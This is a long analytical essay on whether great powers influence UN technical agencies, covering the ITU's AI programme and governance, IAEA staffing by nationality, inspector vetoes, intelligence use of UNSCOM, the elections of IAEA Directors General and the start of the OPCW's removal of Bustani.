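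At its 2026 session, the Council allocated more than 11 million Swiss francs of the previous year's savings to uses including a programme for young professionals, agreed staff departures, the backlog of satellite filings, new computer systems and temporary staff for AI work. Any of this money left at the end of 2029 goes into the reserve.

Bogdan-Martin has made AI prominent in the ITU's public work, but she did not start the agency's work on AI. The ITU held its first AI for Good summit in 2017, under Zhao. Its current AI mandate comes from a resolution that member states passed in Bucharest in 2022, before she took office, and another that the standards assembly passed in New Delhi in 2024. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) covers practical projects, training and standards, and refers to a separate request to the Council for more money.

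Bogdan-Martin has had more freedom over partnerships. The AI for Good Global Commission first met in July 2026, with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, the head of the American software company Salesforce, as co-chairs. She is its vice-chair, according to the ITU (2026). The commission can attract publicity and donors, but it can't adopt an ITU standard.

### Would the same charges convict an American?

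A critic could use the same kind of evidence against Bogdan-Martin, who is American. The US government campaigned hard for her, and she has given the head of an American company a prominent place in the ITU's AI work. The agency is spending money to process satellite filings faster, which should help American operators with large constellations. And in 2024, during her term, the standards assembly pushed back proposals that the United States and its allies disliked, which would have given the ITU a larger role in the internet.

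Most of this evidence is weak. Faster processing helps every country with satellites in the queue, including China. The DNS Research Federation, which studies internet policy, describes the 2024 results as hard-won by delegations and organisations that support the global internet, so those groups were mainly responsible for them. Choosing Benioff gives an American executive a platform, much as the Belt and Road agreements gave China one, but neither shows that officials departed from what members had asked them to do.

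There is also evidence against favouritism. The ITU plans to hold its 2027 World Radiocommunication Conference, where states revise the treaty on radio frequencies, in Shanghai. By May 2026 its officials had inspected the venue and sent China a draft agreement for hosting the conference. An American head carrying out Washington's wishes would have had reason to obstruct these preparations, although the Council's decisions would have made that difficult.

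Both heads pleased their home governments, but the public evidence does not show that either captured the ITU, meaning that they made decisions that departed from its mandate and that someone else would have made differently. Zhao's comments on Huawei are the most troubling evidence about either head because he made them himself, about a company from his own country. They are clearer evidence of poor judgement or a personal leaning than of any change in the ITU's work.

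### What the members decided in Doha

The Plenipotentiary Conference of November 2026 re-elected Bogdan-Martin and set the ITU's work for the next four years. On AI, the members agreed to promote secure and interoperable use, to support international standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient communications, and to help developing countries build the necessary skills (Gibson 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). None of the announced priorities gives the ITU power to license AI systems or forbid their use.

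These priorities suit a head who wants the ITU to have a larger role in AI, but they don't settle how large that role should be. Before the conference, the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) supported AI studies that stayed within the agency's technical remit and did not repeat work being done elsewhere. The DNS Research Federation had warned of duplicated work after the 2024 assembly. The amount of duplication will depend partly on which projects the secretariat promotes and which ones companies and governments bring to the study groups.

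The outcome on internet governance is much less clear. China had proposed changes to a resolution on governments' role in managing domain names in non-Latin scripts and other languages, according to CircleID's *ITU Receives New IPv6 and Internet Governance Proposals Ahead of November Conference*. The Asia-Pacific and Arab groups had each proposed amendments on adopting IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol. The public register of proposals does not show whether China wanted governments to have more or less responsibility.

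African countries submitted another amendment two days before the conference opened, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. It concerned how the ITU reviews the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on cross-border services. Governments last renegotiated the treaty in 2012, and it split the membership. Some members wanted to reopen negotiations and others wanted to end the reviews. The Internet Society opposed a new treaty conference because it could lead to binding rules for the internet.

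CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU's closing announcement does not explain how the conference settled these disputes. Of the 179 member states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts, the official record of what the conference adopted, but only authorised users can read the provisional text. The number and subjects of the proposals suggest that the disagreement continues, though Alexander may be right that open battles over internet governance are fading.

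### What a head can do without a vote

When the ITU had to decide whether to keep its conference in Doha, Bogdan-Martin got the question onto the agenda and her staff supplied the first account of the facts, but the decision belonged to governments. Security in the Gulf had become a concern by spring 2026, and officials promised the Council a fresh assessment four months before the conference. Bogdan-Martin then asked for an extraordinary Council session, which met on 25 August. The discussion started from the secretariat's report, according to the RCC (2026), a regional organisation of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. The alternative to Doha was to hold the conference in Geneva in January 2027.

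The members also have real control over money and administration. At the 2026 Council, one committee held ten meetings and considered 90 documents, according to ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026). The Council approved the operational plan for 2027 and asked the secretariat to plan an office in the Pacific after member states proposed a stronger presence there. Members can initiate politically sensitive work too. The secretariat assists both Ukraine and the Palestinians because the Council passed resolutions instructing it to.

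A Secretary-General can speak in public, seek partners and choose among job candidates without a vote by the members, and can decide, within the budget, which problems get management's attention first. These powers can raise a company's reputation or speed up a neglected task. The members must agree before the ITU can create a new treaty obligation, enlarge its mandate or move a large sum of money, and the experts in the study groups must consent to a new standard.

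## Who staffs the IAEA, and what do governments gain from their nationals there?

The head of the IAEA, like the head of the ITU, picks most of the staff without a vote by the member states. On 1 June 2025 the agency had 1,136 regular professional staff, meaning those paid from its regular budget on contracts of at least a year. They came from 108 of the 180 member states, and Western Europeans held about a third of the posts, according to the IAEA's 2025 staffing report.

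UN agencies share a pay scale that runs from P1 to P5 for professionals and continues with D1 and D2 for directors. At the IAEA, one assistant director general and six deputy directors general ranked above the directors. In all, 56 people held posts at D1 or higher.

| Nationality | Posts | Share of all posts | Posts at D1 or above | Share of senior posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 98 | 8.6% | 9 | 16.1% |
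| France | 69 | 6.1% | 6 | 10.7% |
| Austria | 62 | 5.5% | 0 | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 5.4% | 3 | 5.4% |
| Russia | 44 | 3.9% | 2 | 3.6% |
| Italy | 44 | 3.9% | 1 | 1.8% |
| China | 39 | 3.4% | 4 | 7.1% |
| Germany | 29 | 2.6% | 5 | 8.9% |
| Japan | 21 | 1.8% | 2 | 3.6% |

Americans' share of senior posts was nearly twice their share of all posts. China and Germany also had much larger shares of senior posts than of all posts. Austria had 62 nationals but none above P5, probably because Austrians can take a junior post at the Vienna headquarters without moving abroad.

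Americans' large share of senior IAEA posts is fairly new. It doubled from 11 to 22 per cent between 2015 and 2022, while their share of entry-level posts fell from 9 to 6 per cent. These figures come from *State Department Should Better Assess Its Efforts to Increase Employment of Americans* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US government programmes for Congress. The senior share later fell to 16 per cent, a difference of only one or two people.

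### Competence first, then money and geography

Article VII.D of the IAEA Statute makes efficiency, technical competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring, with members' contributions and geographical distribution as secondary considerations. The matching article of the UN Charter mentions competence and geography but not contributions. A large contributor therefore has a better legal argument for posts at the IAEA than at the UN.

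Many vacancies at the agency probably attract more than one competent applicant, which leaves managers with a choice. The agency received an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy between June 2023 and June 2025. It gives special attention to applicants from developing countries and from countries with few or no nationals on the staff. Recruiters recommended 131 candidates from unrepresented and under-represented countries in those two years, and 41 per cent of them received offers, up from 21 per cent in the previous two years. The share may have risen because the agency gave nationality more weight or because the candidates were better.

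Governments that want their nationals hired also have to contend with the agency's other hiring goals. Women received 148 of the 175 appointments to regular posts in the same period, as the Director General tried to reach equal numbers of men and women on the staff.

### How the agency measures a shortage

The staffing report lists two regions as under-represented, the Far East by 52 posts and North America by 31. It describes the calculation as a comparison with each region's share of contributions to the regular budget. North America was about 190 posts short of its budget share, though most readers would take the description to mean it was 31 short.

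According to GAO, the difference arises because the IAEA counts a state as under-represented only if its share of posts is less than half of its share of the budget. A state that pays 5 per cent of the budget, for example, is under-represented only if its nationals hold less than 2.5 per cent of the posts. The agency sets these informal targets only for states that pay at least 1 per cent of the budget. IAEA officials told GAO that they keep the figures for internal purposes and do not use quotas in recruitment.

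The published numbers fit this rule. The agency employed 98 Americans and 29 Canadians, 127 in all. Adding the shortfall of 31 gives a target of 158, which is 13.9 per cent of the staff and about half the two countries' combined share of the budget. Matching their full budget share would take about 316 posts.

The regional figure also understates the American shortfall. Canada has about twice as many nationals as the half-share rule requires, and the agency sets this surplus against the American gap. The United States alone would have been about 45 posts short in 2025 under the 12.6 per cent target that GAO recorded for 2022.

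The North American shortage grew quickly. In June 2021 the region was only two posts short, according to the IAEA's staffing report for that year. Over the next four years the number of Americans fell from 122 to 98 and the number of Canadians from 46 to 29.

### What the new scale of contributions changes

The IAEA sets its members' regular budget contributions by adapting the UN General Assembly's scale for the UN's regular budget to its own slightly different membership. For 2026, the secretariat gave the United States a base rate of 25 per cent, left the rates of the 21 smallest payers unadjusted, and multiplied every other member's UN rate by about 0.962 (IAEA, *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget*, 2025).

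The UN's scale for 2025–2027 increased China's share, and the IAEA first used it for its 2026 budget. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), another UN agency, uses the same scale almost unchanged. China's rate at the FAO rose from 15.256 per cent in *Regular Programme Contributions* (2025) to 20.006 per cent in *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026), while Japan's fell from 8.034 to 6.931 per cent.

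Multiplying the FAO's 2026 rates by the IAEA's coefficient gives a good estimate of what these states pay the agency. The table compares these estimates with the agency's staffing in June 2025.

| State | Estimated base rate, 2026 | Posts at a full share | Posts at a half share | Nationals in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.0% | 284 | 142 | 98 |
| China | 19.2% | 219 | 109 | 39 |
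| Japan | 6.7% | 76 | 38 | 21 |
| Germany | 5.5% | 62 | 31 | 29 |
| United Kingdom | 3.8% | 44 | 22 | 61 |
| France | 3.7% | 42 | 21 | 69 |

These rates exclude a small surcharge that 32 richer states pay towards safeguards, the agency's inspection work, to cover a discount for poorer members. The discount saved China nearly €1.8 million in 2015, according to the Belfer Center's *What Price Nuclear Governance*. It ended for China's group of countries in 2024.

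China now has by far the largest shortage of any single state, at about 70 posts. If staff numbers stayed the same, the Far East's shortage would rise from 52 to about the same number, because surpluses elsewhere in the region roughly cancel out Japan's shortage. Britain and France have more nationals on the staff than even a full budget share would give them.

Article VII.D does not mention a half share, but there is a practical case for one. At full shares, Americans and Chinese would hold about 44 per cent of the posts, leaving much less room for the other 178 members. The agency's choice of yardstick still matters politically, because it makes the American and Chinese claims to more posts look much smaller than a direct comparison with budget shares would.

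A country can have too few nationals on the IAEA's staff for reasons other than discrimination. Americans made up 11.9 per cent of the people who joined the staff from 2016 to 2022 and 13.6 per cent of those who left. American staff in Vienna told GAO about spouses who could not find work and contracts that might not be extended. Hiring took almost seven months on average in 2022, long enough for some candidates to accept a better offer at home. Language is less of an obstacle than at other UN agencies because the IAEA requires only English. A lack of money has also slowed recruitment of all nationalities, and 199 of the agency's 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant in June 2025.

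### What governments hope to gain

The US State Department told GAO that Americans in international organisations "advance U.S. norms and values", including in setting standards. This aim is compatible with the rule that staff act independently, because officials can bring professional habits from home without taking instructions from their government. But a government would not need to care who got which post if it only wanted to spread good professional habits.

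American diplomats were more direct in private. In a confidential cable of 1 December 2009, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, the US mission in Vienna told Washington that it wanted the next head of the IAEA's safety and security department to be someone from a "like-minded country" who shared American views on nuclear safety. The mission urged Washington to find a candidate quickly and to lobby Yukiya Amano, who was about to become Director General.

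The diplomats were mainly worried about France. According to the cable, French managers in the department favoured French staff and influenced documents to suit French industry. The diplomats feared that the department would become an arm of Areva, France's state-owned reactor builder, and that American companies would lose reactor sales.

This is a rival's account, written to persuade Washington to act. But American and other staff at the agency had complained to US officials about the French managers, and Amano's staff had told them how he planned to move the serving deputy out of the post. The Americans were therefore getting useful early news of the agency's internal politics from people in the secretariat.

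The cable's most detailed example is of André-Claude Lacoste, the head of France's nuclear regulator, who chaired an IAEA workshop in November 2009 for countries considering nuclear power. France had four speakers, and no other country had more than two. Lacoste's summary included the French view that newcomers should pay for assistance, and he refused to let participants discuss it. He did this as chair, and could have done so even if the IAEA had employed no French nationals, so the episode is poor evidence of what staff posts are worth.

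### Do some deputy posts belong to certain countries?

In June 2025 the IAEA had six deputy directors general, each running a department. They came from China (technical cooperation), France (safety and security), Italy (safeguards), Morocco (nuclear sciences and applications), Russia (nuclear energy) and the United States (management). The Director General chooses the deputies but submits each name to the Board.

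No rule reserves these posts for any country, but the 2009 cable predicted that Russia would try to "retain" the nuclear energy post, and it did. Two other Russians, Alexander Bychkov and then Mikhail Chudakov, followed Yury Sokolov, who held the post at the time. Americans have also led the management department in succession, from David Waller to Janice Dunn Lee, Mary Alice Hayward and Margaret Doane. The IAEA's staff table for June 2021 shows no American deputy, but Doane took over the department later that year.

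The custom is weaker for China and France. China wanted the technical cooperation post in 2009, but Amano gave it to Kwaku Aning of Ghana, and a Chinese official took it over only in 2015. France won the safety post in 2010 with Denis Flory, despite the American plan to stop it. Juan Carlos Lentijo of Spain succeeded him in 2015, and France regained the post in 2021.

Safeguards is the most sensitive of the IAEA's six departments. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, argued that the head of safeguards, rather than the Director General, is the world's real top nuclear inspector. Recent heads of the department have come from Belgium, Finland and Italy, none of which has its own nuclear weapons. A great power would find it hard to claim the post, because its holder decides where inspectors look and the inspected states would not trust a great power's national.

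These customs give a state a voice in the agency's senior management and the leadership of a department that suits its interests. Russia, for example, is a major exporter of reactors, and the nuclear energy department advises countries that want to build them. A customary post is less useful for changing a particular decision, because a deputy works under the Director General and people from other countries fill most of the department's posts. The custom also weakens the principle that competence comes first, because able candidates from elsewhere may see no point in applying.

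### Staff whom governments pay for

Governments can also place people in the secretariat at their own expense, and the United States does so far more than any other country. According to GAO, Americans made up 65 per cent of the IAEA's junior professional officers and 43 per cent of its secondees at the end of 2022, but only 10 per cent of its regular professional staff.

Junior professional officers are young people whose governments pay for them to work at the agency for two or three years. Sixteen member states, including China and Russia, have arrangements to send them, and members funded 57 between June 2023 and June 2025. At the end of 2022, 41 of the officers were American, six were Chinese and three were Russian. Sponsoring an American for two years costs about $450,000. The experience can help officers win a regular post later, but several Americans complained to GAO that their work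 did not use their technical training.

Cost-free experts are usually more senior, and they bring skills that the agency lacks. *Cost-Free Experts* (2004), by the Subgroup on Safeguards Technical Support, sets out the American rules for sending them to the safeguards department. The sponsor could pay the expert directly, give the money to the IAEA, or share the cost with it. The experts had the same rights and duties as regular staff, but they could not be managers or inspectors, though they could join inspections as technical experts.

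The procedure gave the US government a say in what these experts worked on. The IAEA sent a description of each job to an American committee, which decided whether to fund it. The committee preferred technical work such as safeguards analysis, software and the evaluation of information, and it discouraged requests for administrators. After an expert started, the IAEA sent the American project office a work plan and quarterly progress reports. This gave the US government regular information about projects inside the secretariat, though the procedure did not require experts to take instructions from Washington.

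The project office is part of Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York and has a liaison office inside the US mission in Vienna. It also recruits Americans for regular safeguards posts, according to the laboratory's *International Safeguards Project Office*.

Other members have reason to worry about this dependence, but the agency has reason to accept it. According to a separate GAO report, in 2022 the United States paid $105 million of the agency's regular budget of about $418 million and gave another $31 million in money and services for safeguards. State Department officials justify the junior posts by pointing out that the agency's workload is growing while its regular budget is not. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* warns that voluntary funding can give donors disproportionate influence over the agency's priorities. A donor can get its preferred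 project started years earlier by paying for the staff to do it.

Consultants are a less promising route to influence for a great power. The agency had 280 of them in June 2025, and it hires them as individuals for specific tasks. Of these, 23 were Indian, 20 Austrian, 16 British, 12 American and 11 Chinese. The agency's contracts contain rules on conflicts of interest, including commercial ones.

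### Who may inspect a country

The IAEA has around 275 safeguards inspectors, according to an undated IAEA brochure. Under the agency's standard safeguards agreement, the Director General needs a state's consent before assigning an inspector to it. He must give the state the candidate's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. The state can also withdraw its acceptance at any time, and the Director General must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, he can take the matter to the Board.

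This veto limits what a great power can gain from having nationals among the inspectors. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to generally accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. The United States has had none with Iran since 1980, so even a large number of American inspectors at the IAEA would not have given Washington its own observers in Iranian plants.

Iran has used the veto repeatedly. In January 2007 it barred 38 inspectors after the Security Council imposed sanctions. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several more, whom Grossi described as about a third of the core group of experienced inspectors in Iran. Iran linked the decision to pressure from the United States and its European allies at the Board. Grossi accepted that the agreement allowed this but condemned it as a serious blow to the agency's work. The agency can replace an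 inspector within months, but the replacement may need years to learn a complicated enrichment plant well enough to notice changes.

The dispute became much more hostile after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused Grossi of bias and said his conduct had helped bring about the Board's resolution and the attacks. Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and Iranian politicians and newspapers accused inspectors of spying. Grossi replied that his report had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, and so could not have justified a war.

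Iran has a reasonable complaint about leaks, since the agency's confidential reports regularly reach the press. But a newspaper summary of uranium stocks is very different from an inspector passing targets to a foreign air force, and Iran has not published convincing evidence that any inspector has done that.

Intelligence more clearly travels in the other direction, from governments to the agency. Tariq Rauf, a former senior IAEA official interviewed in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), said that the state supplying the intelligence often insists on anonymity and that the agency cannot verify such material independently. The agency can use the material as a reason to ask questions, but it needs further evidence before it acts. A government with good spies can therefore influence what inspectors ask about without employing any of them.

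### How American intelligence used the inspectors in Iraq

Iran's suspicions have a precedent in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM relied heavily on experts whom governments lent and paid for, and on those governments' equipment, including an American U-2 spy plane that photographed sites.

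Iraq hid weapons and documents from the inspectors, so UNSCOM began to eavesdrop on the Iraqi units that moved this material. This served its mandate, but the same units protected Saddam Hussein, and their radio traffic was valuable to anyone who wanted to overthrow or bomb his government. UNSCOM could not process the recordings itself and depended on governments, above all the United States, to do it.

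In January 1999 American officials acknowledged to the press that US intelligence officers had worked undercover on the inspection teams. That March, The Washington Post reported that American technicians had also hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's system of remote monitoring cameras. According to the newspaper, the equipment intercepted Iraqi military communications for nearly three years without UNSCOM's leaders knowing.

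UNSCOM had approved the eavesdropping on Iraq's concealment effort, and its leaders could argue that they needed the help, but the hidden equipment served only the United States. Neither operation required an American to head the commission. Rolf Ekéus, a Swede, and then Richard Butler, an Australian, led it during those years. The United States got its access through staff it lent and equipment that the commission could not build or check itself.

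The disclosures helped end UNSCOM. Its inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq refused to let them return. A year later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. The UN employed UNMOVIC's inspectors and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue. The commission's head, Hans Blix, a former Director General of the IAEA, wanted governments to supply intelligence without receiving any in return.

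### What the IAEA may do with what it learns

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement forbids the agency to give any state, organisation or person information it obtains through inspections, with narrow exceptions. The agency may give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it for their work, and it may publish summaries about nuclear material if the Board and the states concerned agree. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement that many states have signed, requires the agency to have a strict system for protecting secrets, including procedures for dealing with breaches. The Board approves this system and reviews it periodically.

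These rules cover both regular staff and cost-free experts, but they work best when the agency can see who has opened a file. They are much weaker against an official who remembers what he read and describes it in conversation. If the agency finds out, it can dismiss him but not imprison him, and a home government that received the information would have little reason to prosecute.

A state under inspection may also want the agency's secrets, because a government that knows what the inspectors know can prepare its answers in advance. In its May 2025 report on Iran, the secretariat told the Board that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents. Grossi said publicly in June that there was clear evidence of this.

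## Can a great power choose, steer or remove the head of a technical agency?

The Director General of the IAEA has so much say over hiring, confidential information and reports, so a great power that can't fill the secretariat with its own nationals can still try to influence who holds the post. The best-documented attempts are American, partly because so many US diplomatic cables have leaked. Russia and China may have tried just as hard without as many of their documents becoming public.

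No national of a great power has led the IAEA since 1961, when its first Director General, the American Sterling Cole, left after one term. Cold War rivalry led members to seek someone from a neutral country, according to Rauf (2019), in *The IAEA*. Two Swedes, Sigvard Eklund and Hans Blix, held the post for the next 36 years. In 1991 the Philippines complained that all the agency's heads had come from just two countries and called this a "policy of denial", according to an IAEA record of that year's General Conference. Mohamed ElBaradei of Egypt became the first head from a developing country in 1997. Great powers no longer put forward their own nationals, so they compete over which other country's candidate wins.

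### Two-thirds of 35 votes

A candidate to head the IAEA needs two-thirds of the Board, and the General Conference must then approve the choice, which it traditionally does by consensus. If nobody reaches two-thirds, nominations start again (IAEA, 2005).

Rauf describes the procedure the Board adopted for 2019. The chair first seeks a consensus, using informal straw polls if necessary. If that fails, the Board votes in closed session and drops the weakest candidate after each ballot. The last two candidates face each other in up to three more ballots. If neither reaches two-thirds, the Board chooses a "leading candidate" by simple majority, then votes yes or no on that candidate. If the leading candidate fails, the Board votes yes or no on the other, and if both fail, it asks for new nominations.

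A candidate needs two-thirds of the Board's votes, not counting abstentions, according to the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/March Board* (2009). If all 35 members vote, a candidate needs 24 votes, so 12 governments can block anyone. No single government has a veto, and even the largest contributor has to find 11 others to stop a candidate. If one member abstains, 23 votes are enough to win.

### ElBaradei's third term, 2005

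The United States tried and failed to deny ElBaradei a third term in 2005. It officially cited a non-binding recommendation, adopted by some UN members in Geneva, that heads of UN agencies serve no more than two terms. But the United States and ElBaradei had also quarrelled over Iraq and Iran. Before the 2003 invasion, ElBaradei reported that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and American inspectors confirmed this after the war. On Iran, some Western officials wanted him to say that the Board should find the country in non-compliance because of its violations, a finding that would have sent the case to the Security Council. According to Pomper's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term*, he replied that his reports contained all the facts and that the member states had to make the political judgement.

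American officials looked for a rival candidate but did not find one. Australia's foreign minister, Alexander Downer, publicly declined, and two Japanese diplomats also appear to have refused. Possible candidates from Brazil and South Korea were weakened because the agency was questioning their countries' nuclear programmes. One Western diplomat told Pomper that nobody would come forward without support, which they could not get until they came forward.

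*IAEA Leader's Phone Tapped* (Linzer, 2004) reported that the Bush administration also had dozens of intercepts of ElBaradei's phone calls with Iranian diplomats and was studying them for material to use against him. Three officials who had read the intercepts said they contained no evidence of wrongdoing, according to passages of Linzer's article quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Wiretapping ElBaradei*.

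In April 2005 the United States formally declared its opposition to ElBaradei's reappointment as head of the IAEA, and the agency's Board put off its decision until June to avoid a showdown (JURIST's *IAEA postpones decision on ElBaradei reappointment after US voices opposition* (2005)). The delay gave American diplomats time to look for allies, but no other Board member joined them, according to RFE/RL's *IAEA Head Appointed To Third Term* (2005). Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice met ElBaradei on 9 June, and the United States dropped its objection. On 13 June the Board recommended him by consensus.

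One Western diplomat said that Washington hoped for a tougher stance on Iran in return (Dawn's *ElBaradei reappointed head of IAEA*). In September the Board declared Iran in non-compliance, days before the General Conference approved ElBaradei's new term (JURIST's *IAEA chief approved for third term*, 2005). But governments made the non-compliance finding, based on violations that ElBaradei had been reporting for two years. The United States got the finding it wanted from the Board even though it had lost the fight over who would lead the agency.

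### How one abstention elected Amano

The next election, in 2009, was much closer. Western governments generally backed Yukiya Amano, Japan's ambassador in Vienna, while Abdul Minty of South Africa drew most of his support from developing countries. In March, neither won two-thirds of the vote in six ballots over two days, according to PBS (2009). The Board reopened nominations and voted again on 2 July, with Luis Echávarri of Spain as a third candidate.

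The table shows the ballots of that day and those of 2019, when Rafael Grossi of Argentina won.

| Election | Ballot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | First | Amano 20, Minty 10, Echávarri 5 |
| July 2009 | Next three | Amano 23, Minty 12 each time |
| July 2009 | Yes-or-no vote on Amano | 23 yes, 11 no, 1 abstention |
| October 2019 | First | Grossi 15, Feruta 14, Zerbo 5 |
| October 2019 | Second | Feruta 17, Grossi 16 |
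| October 2019 | Third | Grossi 20, Feruta 14 |
| October 2019 | Last | Grossi 24, Feruta 10 |

In 2009, Amano had 23 votes in each of his last four ballots and won only because one of Minty's supporters abstained in the final one. These figures come from *IAEA/DG Race* (2009), a confidential cable that the US Mission in Vienna sent on the afternoon of the vote. American diplomats believed that Russia and Spain had switched to Minty after Echávarri was eliminated, to block Amano.

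A week later Amano thanked the Americans over lunch and twice mentioned their influence on Argentina's abstention, which he considered crucial (the US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA/DG* (2009)). He also credited Australia, and he credited France with bringing along the EU members of the Board other than Spain. Amano had good reason to flatter his hosts, and a secret ballot leaves no proof of who abstained. But Japan's foreign minister had separately thanked the US Secretary of State for influencing Argentina, so the Japanese government probably believed the United States had done so. If it was right, the United States decided the election by persuading one government to abstain, which is a smaller request than asking it to change sides.

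### What the Americans got from Amano

In October 2009, two months before Amano took office, US diplomats reported that he had described himself as "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, including senior appointments and Iran. The wording is the diplomats' own, from the US Mission in Vienna's cable *IAEA* (2009), and they had an interest in showing Washington that their candidate was a success. In the same conversation, Amano told them that developing countries rightly expected him to be fair-minded and independent, and that he would have to make concessions to those countries. The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks cable portrays IAEA chief as 'in US court'* quoted the cable when it became public.

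On appointments, Amano gave the Americans useful advice and early information. He told them that Russia insisted on keeping its customary post in nuclear energy, and he warned them never to give up their own post in management because they would not get it back. He offered them a senior post in nuclear security and agreed, at their suggestion, to press France and Germany to accept a larger budget. He also planned to replace Rauf, then a senior adviser to the Director General, with someone closer to his own thinking, which the diplomats welcomed. But the Americans did not get everything they wanted, since the safety post still went to France.

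ElBaradei had tried to mediate between Iran and the West. According to the cables, Amano told the Americans that the agency was a party to Iran's safeguards agreement and could not also be an intermediary. A Director General can make this choice without a vote, and it affects what the agency says in public and whom its head visits.

It is harder to tell whether Amano's outlook changed the technical findings. Before taking office, he asked Olli Heinonen, ElBaradei's head of inspections, whether the agency should write its reports on Iran and Syria differently. His first report on Iran, in February 2010, was blunter than ElBaradei's and raised the possibility that Iran was still working on a nuclear warhead. In November 2011 the agency published a long annex on suspected weapons research. Inspectors had collected much of the evidence for both documents under ElBaradei, so Amano seems to have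 had more effect on how much the agency disclosed and how plainly it wrote than on what it knew.

Amano's milder assessment of December 2015 found no credible signs of weapons work in Iran after 2009. By then the United States had negotiated its nuclear deal with Iran and wanted the Board to close the matter. The harsher and milder reports each suited American policy when they were issued, but both were also defensible readings of the evidence.

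American support also created problems for Amano. *Ten Lessons from September's IAEA Diplomacy* (Hibbs, 2010) describes growing conflict in the agency's governing bodies within a year of his arrival, as Iran, Syria and their supporters attacked his hands-off approach to Israel. A head who appears to belong to one side finds it harder to persuade the other to accept his reports.

The United States had argued for term limits against ElBaradei, but it seems to have cared less about them when it liked the Director General. US diplomats raised the subject with Amano in July 2009, and he repeated a campaign promise not to seek a third term but asked them to delay any formal rule. He began a third term in 2017, and the Board did not object.

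### Grossi's election and his campaign for the UN

Amano died in July 2019, during that third term. Cornel Feruta of Romania became acting Director General and ran for the permanent post against Grossi and Lassina Zerbo of Burkina Faso. After Zerbo was eliminated, Feruta led by one vote (IAEA, 2019). Grossi overtook him in the next ballot (IAEA, 2019, second notice). Grossi won on 29 October with 24 votes, the number he would have needed if the whole Board had voted (Dalton, 2019, *Agency Announces Argentina's Rafael Grossi As New Director-General*).

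Grossi gained eight votes in the last two ballots, and the Board has not published the reasons. Diplomats told reporters that the United States preferred him, but no leaked cables show what it did to help. Two months earlier, Rauf had warned that pauses between ballots gave governments time to trade votes across organisations, promise senior posts, or offer loans and paid "technical visits". He proposed holding the ballots without a break, but did not accuse any of the candidates. In 2009, UN inspectors had reported similar allegations about elections at other agencies.

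Grossi is now a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN Secretary-General on 1 January 2027. Unlike the contest in Vienna, this one requires a candidate to win nine of the 15 votes in the Security Council, and any of the five permanent members can veto the choice. In the seventh straw poll, on 30 October 2026, Grossi came second with nine votes encouraging him and four discouraging, according to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 7th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). After the ninth poll, the American ambassador called on candidates without enough support to "step aside" (Massoud, 2026, *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution*).

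Grossi stayed in the race and did worse. AsiaOne's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that in the tenth poll, on 30 November, seven members encouraged him and eight discouraged him, including three of the five permanent members. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes to four, but two permanent members opposed her as well. The Council had still not agreed on a candidate by 4 December.

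The ballots are secret, but three permanent members voted against Grossi, so at least one of them must have been the United States, Britain or France. This does not fit well with Iran's view that he serves the West, though a government may have voted against him for reasons unrelated to Iran. For example, several countries want a woman to be Secretary-General for the first time.

The campaign creates a conflict of interest even if Grossi has handled it honestly. The five governments that could veto his promotion also sit on the IAEA's Board, and he reports to them on matters in which they have a strong interest. His reports have not consistently helped any one of them. In November 2025, for example, he told the Board that the agency had not verified anything at the bombed Iranian sites (IAEA, 2025), so his report gave Washington no confirmation of what the bombing had achieved. A rule against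 seeking another international post while in office would remove the doubt, but it would discourage ambitious candidates.

Grossi's second term as head of the IAEA runs until December 2027, and the agency's Statute doesn't limit the number of terms. If he left early, the Board could appoint an acting head and open nominations, as it did in 2019.

### The removal of José Bustani

In these elections the United States tried to influence who was appointed or reappointed, but at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) it removed a head in the middle of his term. The OPCW inspects chemical plants and checks that members destroy their chemical weapons. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000 the members reappointed him by acclamation, a year early, to a second term that would have ended in May 2005.

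On 28 February 2002 the American representative asked Bustani, the head of the OPCW, to resign. The United States made its full case for removing him at a special conference of the members that April. In Mahley (2002), *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, the American representative, Donald Mahley, accused Bustani of overspending in 2000, giving members unreliable financial information, treating staff arbitrarily and ignoring the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body. Mahley conceded that Bustani had not caused all of the organisation's financial problems, but said poor management had made them worse and inspectors were doing much less work as a result.

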